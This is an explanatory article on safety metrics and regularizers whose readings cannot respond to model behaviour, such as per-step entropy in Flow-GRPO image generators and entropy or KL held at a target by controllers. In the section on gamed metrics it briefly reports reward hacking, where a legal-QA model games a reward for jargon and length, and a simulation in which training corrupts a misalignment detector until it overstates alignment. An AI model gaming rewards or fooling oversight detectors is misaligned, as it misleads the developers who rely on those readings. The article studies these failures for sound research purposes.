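# Safety metrics and regularizers whose readings are fixed by design

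## What it means for a metric to be fixed by design

Developers who train an AI system track numbers such as how varied its outputs are, how far it has moved from the model they started with, and how much private data it might reveal. Some of these numbers cannot change when the property they stand for changes. They behave like a room thermometer wired to the thermostat's dial, which shows 20 whenever the dial is set to 20, even with the window open in January.

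Instruments like this have done damage outside AI. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor for more than two hours. Control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, according to the US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The panel light correctly showed the signal sent to the valve, but not the valve's position. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), a one-page summary for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

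In what follows, a *reading* is the value a metric reports during training or use, and a *setting* is a number the designers chose, such as a noise level, a target or a sample count. Write the reading as $M(\text{model}, \text{settings})$. Then $M$ is fixed with respect to a behavior $B$ if $M$ does not change when $B$ changes and the settings do not. Put more exactly,

$$M(m_1, s) = M(m_2, s)$$

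for any two models $m_1$ and $m_2$ that the training run could produce and that differ in $B$. The words "with respect to" matter, since the miswired thermometer is an excellent indicator of where the dial stands. So does the clause about settings. A fixed reading need not be a flat line: if the designers lower a noise level step by step over a run, a metric that depends only on the noise will slope across the chart and look perfectly alive.

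A metric fixed by design lacks what metrologists call sensitivity. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines a measuring system's sensitivity as the change in its reading divided by the change in the quantity it measures. A thermometer that rises 3 degrees when the room warms by 3 degrees has a sensitivity of 1. The thermometer wired to the dial has a sensitivity of 0 because its reading doesn't change when the room warms.

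### Policy, reward, entropy, KL divergence and advantage

Most known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. A toy model can illustrate the quantities involved. When asked to name a color, it answers red half the time, blue a quarter of the time and green a quarter of the time.

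Those probabilities are the model's *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$ given input $x$. Here $\pi(\text{red} \mid x) = 0.5$. A language model builds its outputs from tokens (words or pieces of words). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two tokens at 0.5 and 0.4 make an answer with probability 0.2.

The *reward* $R(x, y)$ is the score. Suppose the scorer pays 1 for red and 0 for anything else. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

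$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y),$$

which starts at 0.5. Say that after some training the model answers red 90% of the time and blue and green 5% each. The expected reward is now 0.9.

*Entropy* expresses how spread out the policy is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The toy model's entropy, computed with natural logarithms and so measured in nats, starts at 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers, and falls to 0.39. The model's answers have become less varied, and entropy reflects that here. Whether it does so in other settings depends on which distribution the developers compute it for.

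*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) expresses how far the policy has moved from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. For the toy model it is 0.37 nats. People call it a distance only loosely, because swapping the two distributions changes it to 0.51. Nobody can compute the sum over every text a language model might write, so training software estimates it from sampled outputs, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) explains. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of each sample's probabilities under the two distributions. This is 0.59 when the toy model answers red and −1.61 when it answers blue or green, and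 its long-run average is the same 0.37.

KL divergence can also serve as a *regularizer*, a term that developers add to the training objective to discourage some kind of change. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ is a setting. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on training language models, shows what policy is best under this objective: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and rescale so that they add up to one. With $\beta = 1$ the toy model should end up answering red 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$ the figure is 98%, and with no penalty it is 100%. A penalty that works, in other words, changes where training ends.

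So the same quantity can serve as a measurement, a penalty, or both. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, and his lecture includes a run with $\beta = 0$, where the curve is used only for monitoring. He reports that recent training recipes for models that use tools, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty altogether.

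The last piece is *GRPO*, group relative policy optimization, a widely used training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an output ought to score. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs (64 in the original work), scores them, and gives each an *advantage*, its score relative to the group:

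$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four answers to the color question score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are 1.73 for red and −0.58 for each of the rest.

Those four numbers sum to zero, apart from rounding, because subtracting the group's mean always makes the sum zero. A chart of the average advantage would therefore stay flat at zero whether the model learned to say red, learned to say green, or learned nothing. This fixed reading is harmless because anyone who knows the formula can see the cancellation. Fixed readings cause trouble when the cancellation takes a few more steps to find.

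### Four routes to a fixed reading

A metric or regularizer can end up in this condition in at least four ways:

- **The formula contains only settings.** Once someone works through the algebra, nothing about the model's behavior remains in it, as Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, showed for the entropy of certain image generators.
- **A controller holds the value at a target.** Whenever the reading strays, software adjusts something else to bring it back, which is how the first project to train language models on human feedback treated KL divergence, by Lambert's account.
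- **The reference moves with the model.** The distance starts again from zero each time the training program copies the current model into the reference's place, a step that the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* takes at the start of every round.
- **The value moves but its training gradient is zero on average.** The penalty rises on the chart as the model drifts and yet exerts no consistent pull on it, a result that Shah and colleagues derive for the simplest KL estimate when developers place it directly in the training loss.

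These cases fit the definition to different degrees. A formula made of settings fits it exactly. Under a controller, the KL formula would still respond to any model, but the controller keeps the run from producing models whose KL is far from the target. This is why the definition refers to models that the run could produce. With a moving reference, the reading is fixed with respect to total drift and little else. If each of ten training rounds takes the model 0.3 nats from its latest reference, the chart shows ten climbs to 0.3, whether the rounds undo one another or all move the model in the same direction.

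The zero-gradient penalty does not strictly have a fixed reading. Its value is correct, but its average effect on training is fixed at zero for any $\beta$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes it as having the "correct value but wrong gradient". It belongs here because a developer who sees a coefficient in the configuration file and a KL curve on the screen will reasonably conclude that the penalty is restraining the model.

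The problem has no settled name in the literature. The term "fixed reading" and the grouping of these cases are new here, and a reader could fairly object to both. The four mechanisms have different mathematics and different remedies, and a controller that holds KL at its target is working as designed. They are grouped because in each case someone infers something about the model from a number, or from the presence of a penalty, that would have been the same had the model behaved differently. The same kind of check also exposes all four, in which someone deliberately changes the model's behavior, leaves the settings alone, and sees whether the reading changes.

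The idea has at least one clear precedent under another name. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of an input, often an image, that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. People had judged these methods by eye, and the highlighted images looked sensible, but some of the methods turned out not to depend on the model or on the data it had learned from. The paper compares them to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a photograph without a trained model.

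### Gamed, saturated and misdirected metrics

Metrics fail in other ways, and it is easy to file a fixed reading under the wrong one.

The most familiar problem with metrics is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once people or programs optimize for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in language models a high score usually goes along with real quality early in training and with superficial features later. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. The rewarded score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because the share of outputs with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. This is an imperfect example of Goodhart's law, since the correlation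 between the score and correctness stayed near zero during the run, and the score may never have tracked correctness. But the score did change substantially as the behavior got worse.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following work by Manheim and Garrabrant. The proxy may correlate only imperfectly with the goal; strong optimization may reach a range where the correlation breaks down; the proxy and the goal may merely share a cause; or an agent may manipulate the proxy deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the shared cause with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. All four mechanisms need a proxy that optimization can push upward, and it cannot push a constant. A fixed reading therefore holds steady under any amount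 of optimization, which is awkward because a developer would also hope to see a steady reading from a robust metric on a healthy run.

A metric that training has corrupted can be hard to distinguish from one fixed by design. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, simulates training against a detector of misalignment, in a toy model where training can also alter the detector's bias. The detector increasingly overstates alignment, until it can report full alignment for a model that is half misaligned. By then it is about as uninformative as a metric fixed by design. The difference is that it would have reacted to misalignment at the first step of training.

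A saturated metric has lost its sensitivity near the top of its scale but kept it further down, whereas a fixed reading has no sensitivity anywhere. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those scores are close to the highest observed. It found saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined. A badly damaged model would still score lower on such a benchmark. This is consistent with JCGM's definition of sensitivity, which includes a note that sensitivity can depend on the value of the quantity being measured.

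Other metrics do respond, but to the wrong thing. Psychologists treat this as a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing one wants to make claims about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% require a particular output format that can be difficult in itself. A model's reasoning score on one of these may rise because the model has got better at formatting.

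The same metric can be a poor guide in general and have its reading fixed by design in particular setups. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) examines measures that researchers compute from a network's weights alone, in the hope of judging its performance without test data. One of them, an entropy, had no consistent relation to test accuracy across the training setups. In runs that updated only certain factors of the weight matrices, it stayed roughly constant while accuracy improved. This is probably because the entropy depends on a factor that those runs left frozen, in which case their design fixed its reading.

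### A guarantee is not a gauge

A fixed quantity can still be useful. The maximum-load plate in an elevator gives true and useful information about the cables, but it can't be used to find out how many people are inside, because the number on it is the same whether the car is empty or full.

Differential privacy offers the same kind of assurance. It adds randomness to a computation so that the output looks statistically similar whether or not any one person's data was included. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) stresses that this is a property of the algorithm and not of the dataset, and *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) likewise treats privacy risk as a property of the computation. The guarantee is valuable because it therefore covers every dataset, including ones that nobody has collected yet. But two models trained with the same settings also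 have the same privacy figure, even if one has memorized far more of someone's medical record than the other. The figure limits how much any one record can influence the result, but does not measure how close a particular model comes to that limit.

This defense applies to a fixed quantity only when its value limits the behavior in question. A privacy figure does this if the algorithm runs as specified, and a KL value does it for as long as a controller can hold it near its target. The average advantage in GRPO is zero for every model, good or bad, so it does not limit behavior.

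## Entropy set by the noise schedule in image generators

Image generators provide the clearest case of a formula made only of settings. Developers who train these models with reinforcement learning borrowed the practice of monitoring the policy's entropy and adding a bonus for high entropy if variety seems at risk. In the usual setup, this entropy cannot fall.

### From a deterministic generator to a policy

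Many image generators, including FLUX.dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, use *flow matching*. Generation starts at time $t = 1$ with an array of random numbers and ends at $t = 0$ with an array that a decoder turns into a picture. At each step, a neural network computes a velocity from the current array and the prompt, and the program moves the array a short way in that direction. No randomness enters after the start, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture.

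Reinforcement learning needs a model that tries different things, and GRPO also needs the probability of each step, which is expensive to compute for a deterministic generator. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, got around both problems by treating generation as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt, the time and the current array. The action is the next array, and only the finished picture earns a reward. They then replaced each deterministic step with a random one:

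$$x_{\text{next}} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the mean of the next array, which depends on the network's parameters $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. The schedule $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ sets the size of the noise, and the developers choose the noise level $a$ before training. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) splits the same step into the original deterministic move, a correction, and noise of the preset size. The correction compensates for the noise, so with small enough steps the random generator produces the same distribution of pictures as the deterministic one.

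This works well as a training method, raising Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. With the noise level set to $a = 0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. A level of $a = 0.7$ was about right, and far larger values ruined the pictures and brought the reward to zero.

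### The entropy of one step

Given the current array, the next one follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $s^2 = \sigma_t^2 \Delta t$ in each of its $d$ dimensions. The logarithm of its density is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{\text{next}} \mid x_t) = -\frac{\|x_{\text{next}} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2 s^2} - \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi s^2).$$

Entropy is minus the average of this quantity. A Gaussian draw lies, on average, at a squared distance of $d s^2$ from its own mean, wherever that mean happens to be. The first term therefore contributes $d/2$, and

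$$H_t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) = \frac{d}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\, \sigma_t^2 \Delta t\right).$$

The network affects the distribution only through $\mu_\theta$, which does not appear in the final expression for the entropy. The entropy therefore depends only on the size of the array, the noise schedule and the step length. Tan and colleagues give this proof and call the result constant per-step entropy.

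With ten equal steps and $a = 0.7$, the per-step entropy is −0.09 nats per dimension halfway through generation and −0.78 at $t = 0.2$. Raising $a$ from 0.1 to 0.7 adds $\ln 7$, or 1.95 nats per dimension, to every step of any model. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) applies the method to models that clean up recorded speech and adds noise only in a window of early steps, so the total entropy also depends on how many steps the developers choose to include in that window.

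The proof relies on the network having no control over the variance. Liu and colleagues mention a speech-synthesis project in which the model predicts both a mean and a variance, and training could change the entropy of such a policy. Language models differ from both cases because the network sets the probability of every token.

### A generator with two pictures

A one-dimensional example shows what the formula leaves out. Suppose a generator outputs a number instead of a picture and takes a single random step. Half the starting noises lead to a mean of −1 and the other half to a mean of +1. The step then adds noise with a variance of 0.01, so outputs cluster tightly around −1 and +1.

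The per-step entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \times 0.01)$, or −0.88 nats. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative because a narrow distribution has a density above 1. The entropy of the final outputs is higher by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, at −0.19 nats, because the outputs also vary in which cluster they belong to.

If the scorer gives +1 a slightly higher score and training continues until every starting noise leads there, the generator can no longer produce half of its former outputs. The entropy of its outputs falls by 0.69, from −0.19 to −0.88, but the per-step entropy is −0.88 both before and after training.

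Adding up the entropies of the starting noise and all the steps doesn't help, because the sum is the entropy of the whole path from noise to picture, and every part of it is a setting. In the example, the sum is −0.19 both before and after training, even though training makes it impossible to tell from the output which kind of starting noise produced it. The total still includes the uncertainty about the starting noise, but that uncertainty no longer affects the picture.

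### What happened to FLUX.dev

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in a large model, FLUX.dev, which they trained with Flow-GRPO. The reward came from PickScore, a model that predicts which of two pictures people will prefer. Per-step entropy stayed level while the pictures grew more alike.

They measured variety in two ways. One takes DINO, a vision network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and measures how far apart the features of different pictures lie. The other is the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. To compute it, one builds a table of the similarities between all pairs of pictures, divides the table by the number of pictures $n$, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and takes

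$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 for $n$ identical pictures and $n$ for $n$ pictures with nothing in common. It is 2 for two groups of equal size if the pictures are identical within each group and have nothing in common between groups.

With 100 images for each of 85 prompts, training lowered DINO diversity from 0.70 to 0.54 and the Vendi score from 5.14 to 2.82. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different images, so the variety in 100 images of the same prompt fell from the equivalent of about five different images to fewer than three. Ordinary entropy regularization, which adds the per-step entropy to the objective as a bonus, did no better than training without the bonus, scoring 0.53 and 2.74.

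Tan and colleagues also report a comparison of more methods, with 30 images for each of 400 prompts. In the table below, ImageReward is another model of human preferences, and Tan and colleagues proposed the last two methods.

| Method | ImageReward | DINO variance | Vendi score (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.dev before training | 1.089 | 104.76 | 27.05 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1.375 | 84.17 | 16.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 1.289 | 101.11 | 25.42 |
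| Flow-GRPO with per-step entropy bonus | 1.362 | 88.32 | 20.02 |
| PEC, weight 0.05, PickScore features | 1.446 | 105.01 | 26.11 |
| PEC, weight 0.10, DINO features | 1.327 | 116.97 | 30.41 |

Some Vendi scores in this comparison fall outside the possible range for a set of 30 pictures, which is 1 to 30. One method scores 30.41, and plain Flow-GRPO scores 0.85 when computed from PickScore's features. The scores must be on another scale or come from sets of a different size. The ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the values. Like the DINO variance, it shows a large loss of variety under plain Flow-GRPO.

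Liu and colleagues had already reported this collapse. When they trained for human preferences without a KL penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical results. Their four measures of image quality did not fall. Tan and colleagues added an explanation of why the entropy curve did not show the collapse.

### Why training narrows the pictures

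Policy-gradient training raises the average advantage of the model's outputs. Tan and colleagues show that its gradient equals the gradient of

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_A) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the current samples and $p_A$ is that same policy with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(A)$ and then rescaled. Their argument centers on the first term. A KL divergence with the model in first place puts a heavy penalty on outputs that the target makes rare, and only a light one on missing some of the outputs that the target makes common. Statisticians call this *mode-seeking*, since a model can do well by settling on one peak of the target and ignoring the rest.

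A step in the paper's appendix seems at least as important. Both KL terms contain the policy's entropy, with opposite signs, so the entropy cancels and nothing in the objective rewards variety. With the first term alone, a flexible enough model would match $p_A$, which still includes every kind of picture the old policy could make.

Small preferences then compound from round to round. Two styles might start out equally common, with one having an advantage 0.2 higher than the other. If each round of training reached its target and the gap stayed the same, the odds in favor of that style after 20 rounds would be $e^{4}$, or about 55 to 1. Real runs don't follow the targets this exactly, but they move in the same direction. Language models narrow in the same way, but in them the narrowing lowers the entropy of the tokens.

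### Why the KL penalty helped

The table shows that a KL penalty preserved most of the variety, even though it uses the same Gaussian steps as the useless entropy. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t}.$$

The noise is still a setting, but the KL formula also includes the means. In the one-dimensional example, half of the starting noises used to lead to −1 and now lead to +1. The KL is $2^2/(2 \times 0.01) = 200$ nats for that half and zero for the other, so the average rises from 0 to 100 nats while the per-step entropy stays the same.

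KL measures how far a generator has moved from the original model, not how varied its images are. If the generator swapped which starting noise produced each of its two pictures, its KL would be 200 nats, but it would be exactly as varied as before. The penalty preserves variety by keeping the new model close to an original that was varied, which also discourages changes that developers want. In the comparison above, it recovered about four fifths of the DINO variance that Flow-GRPO had lost, but removed more than half of the improvement in PickScore. Liu and colleagues had a better result. With the penalty, variety did not collapse and PickScore was 23.31, against 23.41 without it. They note that the penalty requires longer training, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

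### Why the entropy bonus was not harmless

The entropy bonus affected training, although a term whose value cannot change should not. In the 400-prompt comparison, it reduced the model's gain on an aesthetic score by almost three quarters, and DINO variance rose slightly. Tan and colleagues also saw the entropy term disturb training in runs with DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method for image generators. They attribute such instability to unstructured randomness that competes with the reward.

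The algebra suggests two ways this can happen. The entropy is constant only as an average over all possible draws, and training programs work with samples. For a single sample, the gradient of the bonus with respect to the predicted mean is $-\epsilon/s$ in each dimension. This gradient averages to zero, but its typical size is 10 when $s = 0.1$, as in the example, and it grows as the preset noise gets smaller.

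The other effect appears when the program reuses samples. In GRPO the old policy draws a batch, and the program may then update the model several times on that batch. If it computes the bonus as the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the old samples, the expected value is no longer the entropy. It is

$$H_t + \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{old}}\|^2}{2 s^2},$$

the constant plus the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. The program maximizes this, so the bonus pays the model for moving away from its previous version, in any direction. Whether this occurred in the DDPO runs depends on how the software handled the batches. In either case the entropy chart would show nothing unusual.

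### Measuring the outputs instead

The quantity that fell in the two-picture example was the entropy of the final outputs, and for a deterministic flow there is an exact way to compute it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, use a formula that follows one sample from its start $u_0$ to its end $u_1$:

$$\log p(u_1) = \log p(u_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\left(\frac{\partial v_\tau}{\partial u}\right) d\tau.$$

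The trace is positive where the velocity field $v$ spreads neighboring points apart and negative where it squeezes them together. The entropy now depends on the trained network, so a model that maps many starting noises to one kind of output has a lower entropy. Computing the trace requires summing one derivative per dimension at every point along the path. Zhang and colleagues tried this method on a standard control problem, which is far smaller than an image generator.

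*PolicyFlow* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2026) considers this calculation sound but says it takes too much computation at scale. Its alternative regularizer acts directly on the velocity field to spread points out, much as particles spread in a liquid. In a simulated maze, an agent with this regularizer explored nearly every reachable place, while one with a plain Gaussian policy covered much less. The method never computes an entropy, so it doesn't provide a reading of one.

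Tan and colleagues chose to work with features of the pictures. Their *perceptual entropy* passes each step's result through an encoder $\phi$, a frozen network such as DINO, and measures how far the features land from those of the predicted mean $m$:

$$H_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{next}}) - \phi(m)\|^2}{2 s^2}\right] + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi s^2).$$

Two methods use this entropy. PEC, the perceptual entropy constraint, rewards the model for a high value. PCVAE penalizes the KL divergence between the distributions of the features and of the compressed space where the model builds its pictures. Training became unstable when these terms were added to the objective separately, so they were put into the reward, where GRPO normalizes them together with the score for the picture.

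PEC with a weight of 0.05 matched the untrained model's DINO variance and had a higher ImageReward than plain Flow-GRPO. A weight of 0.10 produced more variety but lower quality. PCVAE with a weight of 0.03 produced higher quality but less variety, with an ImageReward of 1.489 and a DINO variance of 92.07. Each iteration took 1% to 3% longer, and peak memory rose from 78.7 to at most 79.2 gigabytes.

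The overall score that Tan and colleagues devised deserves less weight because it depends on which other methods are in the table. They rescale each metric between the worst and best values in the table, then average the results. The best version of PEC scores 0.734 in one table, against 0.366 for Flow-GRPO, but the same PEC model scores 0.689 in another table with identical raw measurements.

The features used in training also overlap somewhat with those used for measurement. The encoder can be the reward model's own, and DINO is used both as an encoder and to measure variety. It is reassuring that training with PickScore's features raised variety in DINO's features, and that training with DINO's features raised variety in those of CLIP, a third network.

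A harder question is whether perceptual entropy measures variety at all. Tan and colleagues link it to the variance of the features, but the link is an approximation that holds for a smooth encoder and small steps, and the variance in question is the variance *within one step*, given the current array. Under the same approximation the formula reduces to

$$H_{\text{perc}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J_\phi(m)\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

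where $J_\phi(m)$ contains the slopes of the encoder at $m$. So it reflects how strongly the features react to a little noise in the places the model visits. In the two-picture example, an encoder equally steep at −1 and +1 would give the same reading before and after the collapse. With $\phi(x) = e^x$, which is steeper at +1, the reading would *rise* as the generator lost half of its outputs.

Real encoders are much more complicated than this, and PEC did make the pictures more varied. That result supports using PEC as a regularizer, but a developer who wants to measure variety would do better to generate a batch of finished pictures and compare them. An ablation also leaves part of the gain unexplained. When Tan and colleagues replaced the perceptual entropy in the reward with ordinary per-step entropy, DINO variance was 89.98, against 105.01 for PEC and 84.17 for plain Flow-GRPO. By their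 proof, ordinary entropy adds only randomness from the noise draws to the reward. That randomness may have weakened the pressure toward the favorite style, or the gain over plain Flow-GRPO may be ordinary variation between runs, since the table gives one figure per method and no error range.

The most direct evidence comes from a blind comparison of picture sets from PEC and Flow-GRPO by twenty volunteers, all graduate students or researchers familiar with image generators. They found the PEC set more diverse in 82% of 100 judgments and had no preference in 10%. The two were close on quality, with 38% for PEC and 43% for Flow-GRPO. The study covered only 20 pairs of sets. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the appendix reports that PEC raised the GenEval score from 0.95 to 0.97, but this score measures accuracy and doesn't measure how varied that model's pictures were.

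## Entropy, KL and success rates held at a target

Unlike the image generators' per-step entropy, a language model's entropy changes with training and usually falls. Some developers prevent this with a controller that adjusts part of the training whenever the entropy moves away from a target, offsetting whatever would have changed the reading.

### The thermostat argument

The economist Milton Friedman's newspaper column *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) describes a system of this kind. It compares US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and later inflation to the temperature of the same room with a fairly good one. In the later period, the velocity of money, the rate at which it changes hands, rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell back. Inflation stayed low and fairly stable because the central bank held money growth to 3.2% a year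 during the rise and let it reach 7.5% during the fall. The swing in velocity was therefore visible in money growth but not in inflation.

Let $y$ be a reading, measured as its distance from the target. Let $d$ be the disturbance, meaning the value $y$ would have if nothing intervened, and $u$ the controller's contribution. Then

$$y = d + u.$$

A perfect controller supplies $u = -d$, which makes $y$ zero whatever the disturbance. In a house with the thermostat at 20 degrees, three days might look like this:

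| Indoor temperature without heating | Degrees added by the heating | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| −3 | 23 | 20 |

The weather can be inferred from the controller's effort, which here is the heating, but not from the thermometer. Subtracting the added degrees from 20 gives the first column exactly. *When causation does not imply correlation* makes the same point in statistical terms: in control systems, variables with a direct causal connection can have a correlation indistinguishable from zero. In this house, the weather affects the indoor temperature, but the data would not show a correlation between them.

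Real controllers are imperfect, and how much information stays in the reading depends on their design. A *proportional* controller pushes back in proportion to the current error, so $u = -Ky$ and therefore

$$y = \frac{d}{1+K}.$$

With $K = 9$, a disturbance of −10 degrees cools the room by only 1 degree, because the heating makes up the other 9. The reading is a tenth as sensitive to disturbances as it would be without control, so the change may be too small to notice among ordinary fluctuations. An *integral* controller also adds up past errors and keeps increasing its correction until the error is gone. Once it has settled, a constant disturbance no longer affects the reading.

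A thermometer in a room that a thermostat holds at 20 degrees correctly measures the room's temperature, but it doesn't show whether the weather outside is mild. Similarly, a steady entropy reading under a controller shows that the model's entropy is steady, but not that training has stopped pushing it down.

### Two controllers for token entropy

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) explains why training lowers entropy. Rewarding a token that is already likely makes the distribution narrower, while rewarding an unlikely one makes it flatter. A pretrained model tends to give good answers a high probability, so training usually narrows the distribution. In the paper's experiments, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy.

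An entropy bonus with a constant coefficient is the traditional remedy, but it works poorly here. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, shows a run in which the bonus kept entropy stable for about 200 steps before entropy fluctuated drastically. Several groups have therefore replaced the constant coefficient with one adjusted by feedback.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, use the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less adventurous. The model gives each token $v$ a score $l_v$, and its probability at temperature $T$ is

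$$\pi^T(v) = \frac{\exp(l_v/T)}{\sum_w \exp(l_w/T)}.$$

At $T = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities. After training, the toy color model answers blue 5% of the time at $T = 1$, 7.6% at $T = 1.2$, and 2.6% at $T = 0.8$.

SCOPE-RL leaves the main samples at $T = 1$. To each batch of 4,096 it adds about 64 answers that the model produced at an adjusted temperature, and it keeps only correct ones. The temperature follows the rule

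$$T = \mathrm{clip}(1 + H_0 - H,\ 0.8,\ 1.2),$$

where $H$ is the average entropy per token in the previous update, $H_0$ is the target, and "clip" means that values outside the range move to its nearest end. With a target of 0.5, an entropy of 0.45 gives a temperature of 1.05, and anything below 0.3 gives 1.2. A higher temperature turns up more correct answers that the model considered unlikely, and training on those flattens the distribution. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the samples to correct for the unusual temperature, the control disappeared, so it depends on this deliberate bias.

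Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, change the weights of samples instead. Training on successful answers at normal temperature lowers entropy, and training on failures raises it. EntroPIC multiplies the training signal from successes by $1 + \alpha$ and from failures by $1 - \alpha$, with

$$\alpha_t = K_p\,(H_t - H_0) + K_i \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} (H_k - H_0).$$

The first term is proportional control and the second is integral control. The default gains are $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.01$, and the target is 0.1. Suppose the entropy is 0.06 and was also 0.06 for the previous 125 steps. The proportional term is −0.04 and the integral term is −0.05, so $\alpha = -0.09$. Successes then count for 0.91 of their usual weight and failures for 1.09. The final version applies this weighting only to tokens with a probability above 0.95, which was enough to control the entropy.

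### What control achieved

Both methods improved average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Method | GRPO | With entropy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SCOPE-RL | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SCOPE-RL | 47.7% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SCOPE-RL | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, fresh samples | EntroPIC | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, reused samples | EntroPIC | 49.3% | 54.7% |

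The two studies used different sets of benchmarks, so the rows can't be used to compare the methods. The SCOPE-RL figures in the table also come from one training run per model. In a separate comparison by Wang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three runs per method, SCOPE-RL scored 11.3% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and GRPO scored 7.7%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3 respectively.

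The gain in variety is perhaps more interesting. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem of the 2025 AIME, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 73.3% of the problems at least once. Training with GRPO reduced this to 63.3%, while training with SCOPE-RL raised it to 76.7%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the two methods differ by four.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose as the entropy target increased from 0.25 to 0.50, then fell at higher targets. Targets of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 gave average scores of 53.0, 54.8, 53.5 and 53.1, all above GRPO's 51.6.

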